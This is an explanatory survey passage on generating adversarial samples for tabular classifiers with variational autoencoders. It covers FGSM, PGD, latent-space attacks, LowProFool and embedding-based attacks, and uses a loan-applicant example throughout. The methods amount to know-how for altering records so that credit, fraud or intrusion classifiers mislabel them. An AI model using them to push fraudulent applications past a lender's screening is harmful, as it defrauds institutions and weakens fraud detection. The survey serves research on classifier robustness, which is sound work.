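# Generating adversarial samples for tabular classifiers with variational autoencoders

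## Adversarial samples, tabular data and variational autoencoders

An adversarial sample is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. The best-known examples are photographs with pixel changes too faint for people to see. Classifiers for tabular data, where each input is a row representing one record, with a value in every column, have the same weakness. Banks, hospitals and network operators use these classifiers to score credit, support diagnoses and flag fraud or intrusions. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on tabular classifiers.

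Many standard attack methods were developed for images and work poorly on tabular data. An image remains valid when a pixel takes almost any value, but a table row must follow rules about what its columns can contain and how they relate. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that encodes an input as a distribution over short codes and decodes a code back into an input. A VAE trained on real rows tends to produce rows that look real, so researchers have built attacks around it. They want to know how much this helps compared with changing the columns directly.

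Take an invented loan applicant, whose row in the bank's table looks like this:

| Column | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 41 | number |
| Income | 52,000 | number |
| Average transaction | 80 | number |
| Maximum transaction | 200 | number |
| Employment type | salaried | category: salaried, self-employed or unemployed |

Mixed-type data has both numerical and categorical columns. The applicant cannot change her age, her average transaction cannot exceed her maximum, and her employment type must be one of the three categories, with no intermediate values.

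### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier takes an input x and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. In a typical neural network, a final softmax function then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the label with the highest number. Suppose the bank's classifier computes a logit of 2.0 for "will repay" and 0.5 for "will default". The softmax turns these into about 0.82 and 0.18, so the classifier picks "will repay". To change the label, an attacker has to make the second logit larger than the first.

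An adversarial sample is then a row x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, such that x′ stays similar to x and the classifier no longer returns the true label y. The similarity requirement matters because without it the attacker could submit somebody else's application. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. With only two labels, as in the loan example, the two kinds of attack are the same.

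An attacker's options depend on her access to the model. In a white-box attack, she knows the whole model, including its trained weights, and can compute the gradient of its loss. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on the true label, and the gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each input number increases. In a black-box attack, she can only submit rows and observe the outputs. She may then adjust her row query by query, or train a surrogate model that imitates the target, attack the surrogate with full access, and try the results on the target. Surrogate attacks work often enough that Carlini and Wagner consider the white-box assumption realistic as well as conservative. Grey-box access falls between these cases, such as when the attacker has the training data but not the weights.

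### Turning a row into numbers, and measuring a change

Neural networks accept only numbers, so the employment type needs an encoding. This is usually one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own slot and puts a 1 in the slot that applies. Salaried becomes (1, 0, 0), self-employed (0, 1, 0) and unemployed (0, 0, 1). Numbering the categories 0, 1 and 2 would be shorter, but it would wrongly imply that unemployed is twice as far from salaried as self-employed is.

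The other columns need a common scale. If the bank divides age by 100, income by 200,000 and both transaction columns by 1,000, the loan row becomes a list of seven numbers: 0.41, 0.26, 0.08, 0.20, 1, 0, 0.

Attackers measure the size of a perturbation on lists like this one, with three distances in common use:

- L0 counts how many numbers changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
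- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change.

If the applicant's income rises from 52,000 to 62,000 and her average transaction from 80 to 100, the scaled changes are 0.05 and 0.02. The L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance about 0.054 and the L∞ distance 0.05. Carlini and Wagner concede that, even for images, no such distance perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person.

An attack uses these distances in one of two ways, and *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares them. A bounded attack sets a maximum distance ε and searches within it for the perturbation that raises the loss most. An unbounded attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, with no limit on its size.

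### FGSM and PGD

The simplest bounded attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, so every input number with a nonzero derivative changes by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The L∞ distance between x and x′ is therefore ε.

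Such a crude step works because small changes add up. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input shifts by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, one step of ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

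Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α and corrects the result each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves the row back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Under the L∞ distance, this means clipping any value that differs from its original by more than ε to the nearest end of the permitted interval. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget rather than from x itself, which helps it avoid poor local solutions. Without the random start, it is essentially an older attack, the basic iterative method (BIM).

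PGD became the default benchmark attack through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended in many different places with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better. Their evidence comes from two image datasets, and the conjecture concerns how high the loss can go within the perturbation budget, not whether the result is still a sensible input, which is rarely in question for images.

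### What these steps do to a row

A single FGSM step of ε = 0.1 can make the loan row invalid. If the loss rises with age, average transaction and the two empty employment slots, and falls with every other feature, the step changes the applicant's age to 51 and her income to 32,000. Her average transaction becomes 180 and her maximum 100, which is impossible because an average can't exceed the maximum. Her employment type becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which doesn't match any category. Clipping to the budget fixes neither error, because every value is already within it.

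A larger step does not help with the category. With ε = 0.5, a gradient that points away from salaried and towards self-employed turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0), after the attacker clips the third slot at zero. The attacker could round the result to the largest slot, but when ε is below 0.5 the original slot is still the largest, so rounding undoes the change, and at 0.5 the first two slots tie. An L∞ budget small enough to make only a modest change to income can therefore never switch the employment type.

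The L2 distance has a related fault. It treats every switch between two categories as equally large, whatever the switch means. Changing (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), for example, gives a distance of the square root of 2, about 1.41. Changing the applicant's income by 10,000 gives a distance of 0.05, and even moving an income from the bottom of the scale to the top gives only 1.0, less than a change from salaried to self-employed. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) observe in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that an attacker must therefore either nearly forbid changes to categories or set a distance limit that allows very large changes to the numeric columns.

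Counting changed columns errs in the opposite direction, because it can treat a meaningful change as a small one. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one column differs, but the applicant is now a worse risk, and a bank is right to refuse the loan. The altered row is no longer an adversarial sample in any useful sense, because its true label has changed too.

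Adversarial changes are also easier to notice in a table than in an image, because a table has few columns and a person can read each of them. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang et al., 2024) shows the same FGSM attack on a photograph of a koala and on a medical record from a diabetes dataset. The original and altered photographs look identical, but the records visibly differ. FGSM can spread a change over 784 pixels in an MNIST image but over only seven numbers in the encoded loan row, so with weights of similar size the attacker needs a much larger ε for the same effect.

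Embeddings partly solve the problem with categories by replacing each one-hot vector with a short list of real numbers, trained along with the network's other weights. Categories with similar effects can then end up close together, which makes the distances between them more meaningful. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) extends the idea from single columns to whole rows, using a learned function to map each row into a single continuous space where gradient methods work better. But a point between two embedded categories doesn't correspond to any category, so the attacker needs a way to get back to an actual row, which a VAE's decoder provides.

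### The data manifold

The use of generative models is based on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data in many dimensions lie on or near a manifold of far fewer dimensions. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) gives the example of the Earth's surface, which sits in three-dimensional space, though two numbers, latitude and longitude, locate any point on it.

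*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. Someone who chose every pixel of an image at random, however many times, would practically never get a natural-looking picture, because such pictures fill almost none of the space of possible pixel values. Yet any natural-looking picture can be deformed slightly to produce another. Studies estimate that image datasets have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than pixels, and studies of physics data have had similar findings.

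An attack that stays near this region is called on-manifold. FGSM does not have this constraint. It uses the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and most directions lead off the manifold. An attacker who could move along the manifold instead might cross the classifier's boundary while keeping the input plausible.

The manifold hypothesis is less well supported for mixed-type tables. The measurements that Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite cover images and physics, whereas a column with three categories does not form a smooth shape. Mixed-type data may be closer to a set of separate patches, one for each combination of categories. Also, only some rules about a row reduce the dimension of the data. The rule that total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt confines the data to a surface, but the rule that the average transaction must not exceed the maximum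 only excludes one side of a boundary and leaves the other side at full dimension. A model can capture roughly where rows lie and still be inaccurate near such a boundary. In practice, therefore, "on-manifold" means lying where some learned model places the real data.

### How a variational autoencoder works

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. They model each row x as the result of two random draws. The first produces a hidden code z from a simple distribution, the prior p(z), and the second produces x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. The prior is normally a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, and a neural network, the decoder, computes p(x|z). The continuous space of possible codes is called the latent space.

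Training should make the real rows as probable as possible under this model, which means raising log p(x) for each of them. But p(x) is an integral over every possible code, and it has no workable formula when the decoder is a neural network. Most codes contribute almost nothing to the integral for a given row, so a second network, the encoder, learns which codes could plausibly have produced that row. It takes x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code, and these define a Gaussian q(z|x). For the loan applicant, it might return a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first coordinate.

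The encoder makes the problem tractable through an identity that holds for any q:

log p(x) = L(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with the true distribution of codes given the row. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so L(x) can never exceed log p(x) and is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The gap between L(x) and log p(x) is exactly the encoder's error, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) emphasises, so raising L(x) both approximately raises the probability of the data and improves the encoder.

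Rearranged, the bound becomes something a computer can estimate:

L(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original row, averaged over codes drawn from q. Its negative is the reconstruction loss. This loss reduces to squared error for a numeric column with a Gaussian output of fixed variance, and for a categorical column it penalises a low probability on the correct category.

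The second term of the training objective, the KL term, compares the encoder's distribution with the prior. For Gaussians it is exactly ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the coordinates of the code. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3. Without this term, the encoder could map each row to a small, separate region of the latent space, and points between the regions might decode to nonsense. The KL term draws the codes towards the centre and keeps them spread out enough to overlap. This gives a point between two codes a fair chance of decoding to a plausible row, which an attacker needs when moving through the latent space.

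One obstacle remains. Training needs derivatives of L(x) with respect to μ and σ, but the code z is the outcome of a random draw, and a derivative cannot pass through a draw. Kingma and Welling get round this by moving the randomness outside the network:

z = μ + σ · u

where u is noise from a standard Gaussian. (Most papers write ε for this noise, which has nothing to do with an attacker's budget.) If u comes out as −1 for the loan applicant, her first coordinate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Once u is fixed, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, and derivatives flow through it as through any other layer. Other ways to estimate the gradient exist, but the standard one is too noisy to be practical. Training then repeats a short loop: take a batch of rows, encode them, draw noise, decode, compute the bound, adjust both networks.

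The trained VAE handles some columns of the loan row better than others. For employment type, the decoder can return three probabilities, and taking the largest always gives a real category, unlike (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder returns average and maximum transaction as two numbers, and no term in the training objective requires the average to stay at or below the maximum. If real rows always follow this rule, the decoder's output usually will too, but training doesn't guarantee it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues class VAEs among the models that take no account of manifold structure, and report that newer models produce more realistic data, including diffusion models, which build a sample by removing noise step by step. However, a VAE has an encoder, which gives the attacker a code for this particular applicant to start from.

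### Two ways to attack with a VAE

The more common approach searches the latent space separately for each row. The attacker encodes the row, adds a small perturbation δ to its code, decodes the result and passes it to the target classifier. With white-box access, the attacker can backpropagate the classifier's loss through the decoder to update δ, repeating until the predicted label changes. PGD also uses gradients, but it changes the columns directly instead of the code. The on-manifold attack by He and colleagues works this way in latent space, and keeps δ small so that the altered row stays close to the original.

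The alternative is to train a VAE whose decoder outputs adversarial samples directly. Its objective combines a term that rewards misclassification with terms for reconstruction and the shape of the latent space. Dyrmishi and colleagues call attacks of this type learning-based. After training, each new row needs only one pass through the network, but training takes a lot of data. The attacker also gives up some control, because the same weights have to serve every row, whereas a search can keep working on a row that is hard to attack. Attacks on the VAE itself, for example to corrupt its reconstructions, are a different problem.

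Both approaches inherit the VAE's reconstruction error. Encoding and decoding the loan row without perturbing it may return an income of 50,500 and an average transaction of 86. An attacker who searches the latent space starts from this reconstructed row instead of the applicant's original, so part of the distance between the original and the final sample, and perhaps part of the attack's success, comes from reconstruction error rather than the perturbation.

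## 2017–2023: latent-space attacks on images, time series and process data

In autumn 2017, two groups proposed perturbing an input's latent code instead of the input itself. One wanted to tamper with codes in transit from a sender to a receiver. The other wanted natural-looking adversarial samples, because noise like FGSM's is unlikely to occur in deployment, and because adding noise to a sentence makes no sense. Both believed that a generative model's latent space is smooth, so a small step in it produces a different but still realistic input.

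### One perturbation for every code

Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, imagined a sender who encodes an image with a VAE, a receiver who decodes it, and an attacker who alters the code in between. The attacker adds the same vector Δz to every code:

z′ = z + Δz

They used CelebA, 200,000 photographs of faces labelled as smiling or not smiling, and a VAE that encodes each image as 200 numbers. Adding Δz to a face's code should make the decoded face smile, and subtracting it should remove the smile. They learned Δz by minimising a loss with two terms, one that is high when a classifier fails to give the decoded image the opposite label and one that measures the size of Δz. The attacker computes Δz only once because the same vector works for almost every face.

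In the version that attacked an already trained VAE and penalised the L2 size of Δz, a separate classifier's average confidence was 0.80 on the original smiling faces and 0.98 on the faces that the attack had made smile. It was 0.93 on the original unsmiling faces and 0.95 on those whose smile the attack had removed. Creswell and colleagues note that such unusually high confidence could reveal the attack.

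These images deceive the receiver rather than the classifier, which correctly labels the altered face as smiling. They are therefore not adversarial samples in the usual sense. The experiment shows that a small latent step can change an input's true class while the output stays realistic. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier would count this as a failure, because the true class has to stay the same for the classifier's new label to be wrong.

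An appendix tries a multiplicative version, z′ = z(1 + Δz). If one coordinate of Δz is −2, the corresponding coordinate of z changes sign. This can switch the label only if smiling and unsmiling faces have opposite signs in that coordinate, which VAE training does not ensure. The multiplicative version performed worse, and faces already classified as smiling often came out smiling more. Creswell and colleagues attribute the additive version's success to the nearly linear structure of the latent space, where a straight line between two codes decodes to a smooth transition between two faces. Later comparisons on tabular data include LatentPoison as a baseline under the name DeltaZ.

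### Searching around one input

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched separately for each input. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator G to turn random codes into realistic data while a second network tries to tell the results from real data. They chose GANs because VAEs tend to produce blurrier images. But a GAN has no encoder, so they also trained an inverter I, which estimates the code of a given input. Their adversarial sample is G(z*), where z* is the solution to

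minimise ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ over codes z̃, subject to f( G(z̃) ) ≠ f(x)

and f is the classifier. To solve it approximately, they drew thousands of random codes near I(x), decoded them and submitted the results to the classifier. If no label changed, they widened the search slightly and tried again, and in the end they kept the successful code closest to the start. A second version, which began with a wide range and narrowed it, was about four times faster. Neither version needs gradients, so both work on a random forest, which FGSM cannot attack. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) later describes a similar idea, with an evolutionary search of a GAN's latent space in place of random sampling.

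On MNIST digits, the attack thickened or thinned pen strokes instead of adding noise. In a pilot study with 20 digits, participants judged its changes more natural than those made by FGSM 78% of the time. The more accurate of two classifiers was also harder to fool. The average latent distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% test accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a neural network with 98.71%. Across 80 other networks, accuracy and distance were strongly correlated.

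The experiments on text are closer to the problem of categorical columns, since words, like categories, have no intermediate values between them. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder that turns sentences into continuous codes, and attacked classifiers that label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence said that a man is grilling, and a classifier correctly labelled "The man is walking his dog" as a contradiction. After the attack changed the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier labelled it as following from the first.

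Participants rated 86% of the sentences that fooled one classifier as grammatical and 81% as similar to the original. For a more accurate classifier, the figures fell to 78% and 58%. Fooling a stronger classifier therefore requires searching further from the original, where the true label is more likely to have changed. Zhao and colleagues assume that small latent steps preserve the true label, and acknowledge that larger ones sometimes do not.

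### On-manifold and ordinary adversarial samples

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made the true label part of the definition. For them, an on-manifold adversarial sample x̃ must satisfy two conditions:

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other label y′

The classifier must be wrong, and the original label must still be the most probable one under the real data distribution. An image of a 5 that has turned into a 6 fails the second condition.

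Their attack applies PGD to the code, and later tabular comparisons use versions of it as a baseline. It searches for a latent perturbation ζ that solves

maximise L( f( dec(enc(x) + ζ) ), y ), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

where L is the classifier's loss, and enc and dec are the encoder and decoder. They ran up to 40 gradient steps from each of several random starting points and stopped when the label changed. Some earlier methods had perturbed the image first and then projected it onto the manifold. Stutz and colleagues took every step in the latent space, where they considered a distance limit much more meaningful than one on pixels.

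The encoder and decoder came from VAE-GANs, which combine a VAE with a GAN's second network to obtain sharper images. Stutz and colleagues trained one for each class, so that an altered 5 would come from a model that had only seen 5s. They used four image datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly moved, sheared, scaled and rotated | 960,000 | 40,000 |
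| EMNIST | handwritten characters | 240,000 | 40,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CelebA | faces, labelled male or female | 182,000 | 20,000 |

FONTS serves as a control. Stutz and colleagues generated it themselves, so they knew its manifold exactly and could run attacks with the true decoder as well as a learned one.

They first measured how far ordinary PGD samples lay from the manifold. On FONTS, they searched for the image closest to each sample that the true decoder could produce, and almost always found the original image. Ordinary perturbations therefore leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same result on EMNIST with a cruder estimate of the manifold, based on each image's 50 nearest neighbours. On-manifold samples also existed but were significantly harder to find. On EMNIST, these samples involved changes such as removing the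 tail of an 8.

### Is on-manifold robustness just generalisation?

Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. An on-manifold sample could appear in a test set, unlike an ordinary adversarial sample, which has zero probability under the data distribution. A classifier that gets an on-manifold sample wrong has therefore made a normal test error.

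To check this, they trained five classifiers at each of several training-set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. Test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell as the training set grew. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed with test error, except for networks trained on adversarial samples. Stutz and colleagues also reply to other researchers' arguments that accuracy and robustness conflict. They say that one such argument allows perturbations that change the true label, and that another compares different kinds of network instead of holding the network fixed.

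The results support a close link between on-manifold robustness and generalisation, but the two differ. Test error is an average over randomly drawn inputs, while an attacker looks for the worst input near a given starting point. If a classifier mislabels 2% of possible digits, an attacker may be able to reach one of them from far more than 2% of starting images. More training data can lower both the test error and the attacker's success rate and still leave a large gap between them.

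Stutz and colleagues also tested a defence that follows from this argument, training classifiers with on-manifold samples. Test error on FONTS fell significantly, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and diminished on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs matched the real data less well.

### The learned manifold is only an approximation

That decline points to the main objection to on-manifold attacks: the attacker moves along a model's estimate of the manifold. Stutz and colleagues concede that their samples are not always on the true manifold. One altered A from the learned FONTS model has an irregular shape that no font would produce, and most of the on-manifold CelebA faces are not very realistic.

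Khan and Storkey (2023) studied attacks on VAEs themselves in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*. They describe how a mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the prior distorts the latent space. A slight change to an input can then move its code to a region with almost no real data, where training has not constrained the decoder's output.

Stutz and colleagues have a partial reply. On FONTS, where they knew the manifold, on-manifold samples existed and the link with test error held, so neither finding is just due to a poor generative model. They also kept the learned models' codes between −2 and 2 in every coordinate, away from the sparse outer regions. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they could replace the learned model with transformations known to preserve the label, such as slightly rotating a letter. Training on the worst of these transformations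 restored the improvement in accuracy.

This supports the theory better than it supports any particular attack. A bank has no exact decoder for its loan applications, so it cannot run the FONTS check. Using a separate model for each class does not establish a row's true label either. A row from the "will repay" decoder can be plausible for someone who repays but even more plausible for someone who defaults, and it then fails the second condition of the definition. Handwritten 5s and 6s rarely overlap like this, but borrowers who repay and borrowers who default often have similar applications.

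Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, trained a GAN to alter images with no limit on the size of the perturbation. For attacks aimed at a chosen label, they reported success rates of 92.86% on MNIST and 85.74% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. These figures do not measure how easily the method fools an independent classifier, because the classifier under attack was the GAN's own second network, which was trained to give the altered images the attacker's chosen label.

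### Time series

A multivariate time series is a set of measurements recorded together over time, such as the readings from several sensors on one machine. *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020) described an attack in which a network learns to turn a series into an adversarial version of itself. A follow-up, *Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2021), replaced that network with a VAE.

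Harford and colleagues attacked a fully convolutional neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a series the label of the most similar training series, after stretching and compressing time to align them. It has no convenient gradient for an attacker to follow, so they trained the VAE against a surrogate.

On 30 public benchmark datasets, the VAE produced a higher fraction of successful adversarial samples than earlier generators. It could also attack new series without retraining. The VAE outputs the adversarial samples directly, and Harford and colleagues leave using its latent space to future research.

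### Event logs

Predictive process monitoring uses the steps recorded so far in a case to forecast how it will end. A bank's log might show that a loan application has passed through initial review, document verification and a credit check, with a time and a responsible employee for each step. Like a mixed-type table, such a log contains categories and rules about how they combine.

In *Assessing the Robustness in Predictive Process Monitoring through Adversarial Attacks*, Stevens, De Smedt and colleagues had randomly changed details of the steps but kept their order, because reordering them could create an impossible sequence, such as a credit check before document verification. In *Manifold Learning for Adversarial Robustness in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2023) use a small table to show how random changes can produce unrealistic data. One person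 in the table is 160 cm tall, weighs 50 kg, has a body mass index of 19.5 and is labelled "healthy". Randomly raising the index to 50 keeps it within the column's range but contradicts the person's height and weight, and the "healthy" label would no longer fit.

Their remedy was to alter a case first and correct it afterwards. For each outcome, they trained a VAE built from LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time. They then changed the activity or the employee in the last step or in every step, and passed the altered case through the VAE:

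x′ = dec( enc(x + δ) )

The random change δ does not depend on the classifier's gradient. They tested four kinds of classifier and concluded that training on the projected cases made them more robust while keeping them accurate on new data.

Projection may move a case far from the original and can even change its number of steps. *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2024) therefore added two attacks that work directly on the latent code. Latent sampling draws several codes from the encoder's distribution for the original case, decodes them and keeps the result closest to the original in latent space. The gradient steps attack follows the classifier's gradient through the latent space, so it worked only on the LSTM classifier.

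They compared these with direct and projected changes on eleven prediction tasks, which came from Dutch loan applications, building permits and sepsis patients. The average success rates were:

| Attack | Last step changed | Three steps changed | All steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change | 12.17% | 13.83% | 38.05% |
| Change followed by projection | 45% | 50.08% | 49.04% |

Latent sampling reached 50.17%, and the gradient steps attack 33.17%.

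Reconstruction error could explain much of the VAE's large apparent benefit. Projection raised the success rate of last-step changes from 12% to 45%, although the attacker made the same kind of change in both cases. Latent sampling changed about half of the predictions, even though the algorithm, as described, uses the classifier only to check a sample after choosing it. The gradient steps attack, which does use the classifier to choose samples, did worse even though it was tested on the most vulnerable of the four models.

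The building-permit data would also be hard for any VAE to reproduce, since one of the logs contains 1,280 different sequences among 1,328 cases. The comparison of eight attacks has no control in which the VAE decodes the original case from its unperturbed mean code, so it is impossible to tell how many of these predictions changed because of the attack.

Stevens and colleagues claim that their latent attacks are realistic by design because they stay close to a distribution learned from real cases. The decoder can still produce an unrealistic order of events, such as a credit check before document verification.

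## 2019–2022: what makes an altered row valid, and attacks through a learned embedding

Researchers who attacked tables directly had to decide which changes to a row are acceptable. In 2019, Ballet and colleagues proposed an early answer with LowProFool, which Dyrmishi and colleagues describe as the first work on tabular attacks not tied to one use case. Its premise is that a person checking a loan application pays most attention to the columns that matter for the decision, so the attacker should change the others.

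### LowProFool

LowProFool gives each column i a weight vᵢ, the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between that column and the label. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, and its absolute value runs from 0 to 1. The attack then looks for a perturbation δ that solves

minimise J(x + δ, t) + λ · ‖v ⊙ δ‖

where J is the classifier's loss, t is the label the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The symbol ⊙ means that each column's change is multiplied by that column's weight. The attack takes gradient steps on δ and clips every column to its permitted range after each step. Of the altered rows that change the label, it keeps the one with the smallest weighted distance.

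Suppose that, in the bank's data, the correlation with default is 0.40 for income and 0.05 for average transaction. On the scale used earlier, a change of 10,000 in the applicant's income is 0.05, so its weighted size is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. A change of 0.4, or 400, in her average transaction has the same weighted size. That change could raise her average from 80 to 480, above her maximum transaction of 200. Clipping does not catch this, because it is applied to each column separately and 480 is an ordinary value for average transaction.

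Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on credit and loan data and reported that it fooled classifiers at a high rate with changes imperceptible by their weighted measure. In a later comparison of five attacks, He and colleagues found its changes the most perceptible of the three unbounded attacks. One likely reason is that a column weakly related to the label usually has little influence on the classifier, so the attack has to change it a lot. Correlation is also a crude guide to importance. If both very low and very high values of a column signal a risky borrower, the correlation can be close to zero even though a loan officer would study that column closely.

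He and colleagues also point out that LowProFool applies only to numerical features, because it relies on Pearson correlation. Using it on mixed-type data requires either leaving out the categorical columns or numbering the categories and treating the numbers as continuous. Numbering them brings back the problem of values that lie between two categories.

### Consistency and feasibility

Mathov and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022. They call an altered row x* valid if it meets two conditions:

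- **Consistency:** P(X = x* | y) is above a chosen threshold c. Among real rows with the true label y, a row like x* must be common enough.
- **Feasibility:** x* has the same value as x in every immutable feature.

For numeric columns, the probability of any exact value is zero, so in practice the first condition needs a probability density or rounded values. Raising c makes the altered row more typical and so less likely to stand out, but leaves the attacker fewer rows to choose from.

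Feasibility forbids any change to the loan applicant's age. Consistency covers the rest of the row. If she will repay her loan, changing her from salaried to self-employed with an income of 47,000 would probably pass, because many such people repay their loans. An average transaction of 180 with a maximum of 100 would fail, because no real applicant has that combination. In principle, a single probability condition therefore enforces every rule about how columns relate, without anyone having to write the rules down.

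Other researchers use the same words differently. For He and colleagues, feasibility means that each value stays within its practical range, so an age does not jump from 20 to 120. They treat immutability as a separate property. Dyrmishi and colleagues use feasibility to cover all the structural requirements, including immutable features, legal values and relations between columns.

The list of immutable features also depends on its purpose. He et al. include features that, for ethical reasons, an attacker should not alter, such as gender or ethnic group in a loan application. That makes sense for a bank testing its own model, but only features that a fraudster cannot falsify would stop her.

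### An embedding trained on labels

Mathov and colleagues build a surrogate network, C(f(x)), in two parts. The embedding function f turns a row x into a short list of numbers, and a single layer, C, predicts the label from those numbers.

They train f by metric learning, which teaches a network to place similar items close together. Their version uses a triplet loss, borrowed from systems that recognise the same person in different photographs. It compares three rows at a time:

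loss = max( 0, m + d(a, p) − d(a, n) )

Here a is any row, p is a row with the same label, n is a row with a different label, d is the distance between two rows' embeddings, and m is a margin. The loss is zero once n is at least m further from a than p is. If a is an applicant who repaid, training moves her embedding towards those of other people who repaid and away from those of people who defaulted. For each row in a batch of 32, the network trains on the hardest case, the most distant row with the same label and the nearest row with a different one. Mathov and colleagues then freeze f and train C on top of it.

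This embedding is not a VAE, because it has no decoder, prior or reconstruction loss, and it is trained on labels, which a standard VAE does not use. Mathov and colleagues mention autoencoders as another way to build the embedding but did not use one in their experiments.

This difference affects how similar two rows with nearby codes are likely to be. A VAE has to keep enough information in the code to rebuild the row, so nearby codes usually decode to similar rows. A triplet loss doesn't require this, so two applicants who both repay can have nearby codes even if their ages, incomes and jobs have little in common, especially when the network compresses 52 columns into four numbers, as it did for one of the datasets.

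The attack's objective includes such a distance:

minimise L_adv + ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖₂

The first term is the attacker's goal, such as misclassification, and can also include how hard particular columns are to change in real life. Mathov and colleagues argue that the second term makes x* more consistent because of how they construct f. But f mainly encodes the label, so the term may do little more than stop the attack soon after the row crosses the decision boundary, and it does not ensure that the columns are still consistent with each other.

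### Changing few columns

He et al. measure what they call the sparsity of an attack by the L0 distance, the number of altered columns. They want this number to be low because changes to a table are easy to notice. An applicant also has to back up each false entry, perhaps with a forged payslip or an invented employer.

Another reason Mathov and colleagues count columns is that the scales of real tables make other distances hard to interpret. The smallest and largest values differed by about a thousand in their rental listings and about a billion in their loan data.

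They adapted the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), an image attack that changes only the pixels with the greatest effect on the prediction. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to every column.
2. Select the column with the largest gradient, skipping immutable features and columns already selected.
3. Use the Adam optimiser, a standard method for choosing gradient steps, to compute a change that reduces the attack's objective.
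4. Apply the change to all the columns selected so far.
5. Move each value to a legal one for its column.
6. Stop if the label has changed or no mutable columns remain. Otherwise, return to step 1.

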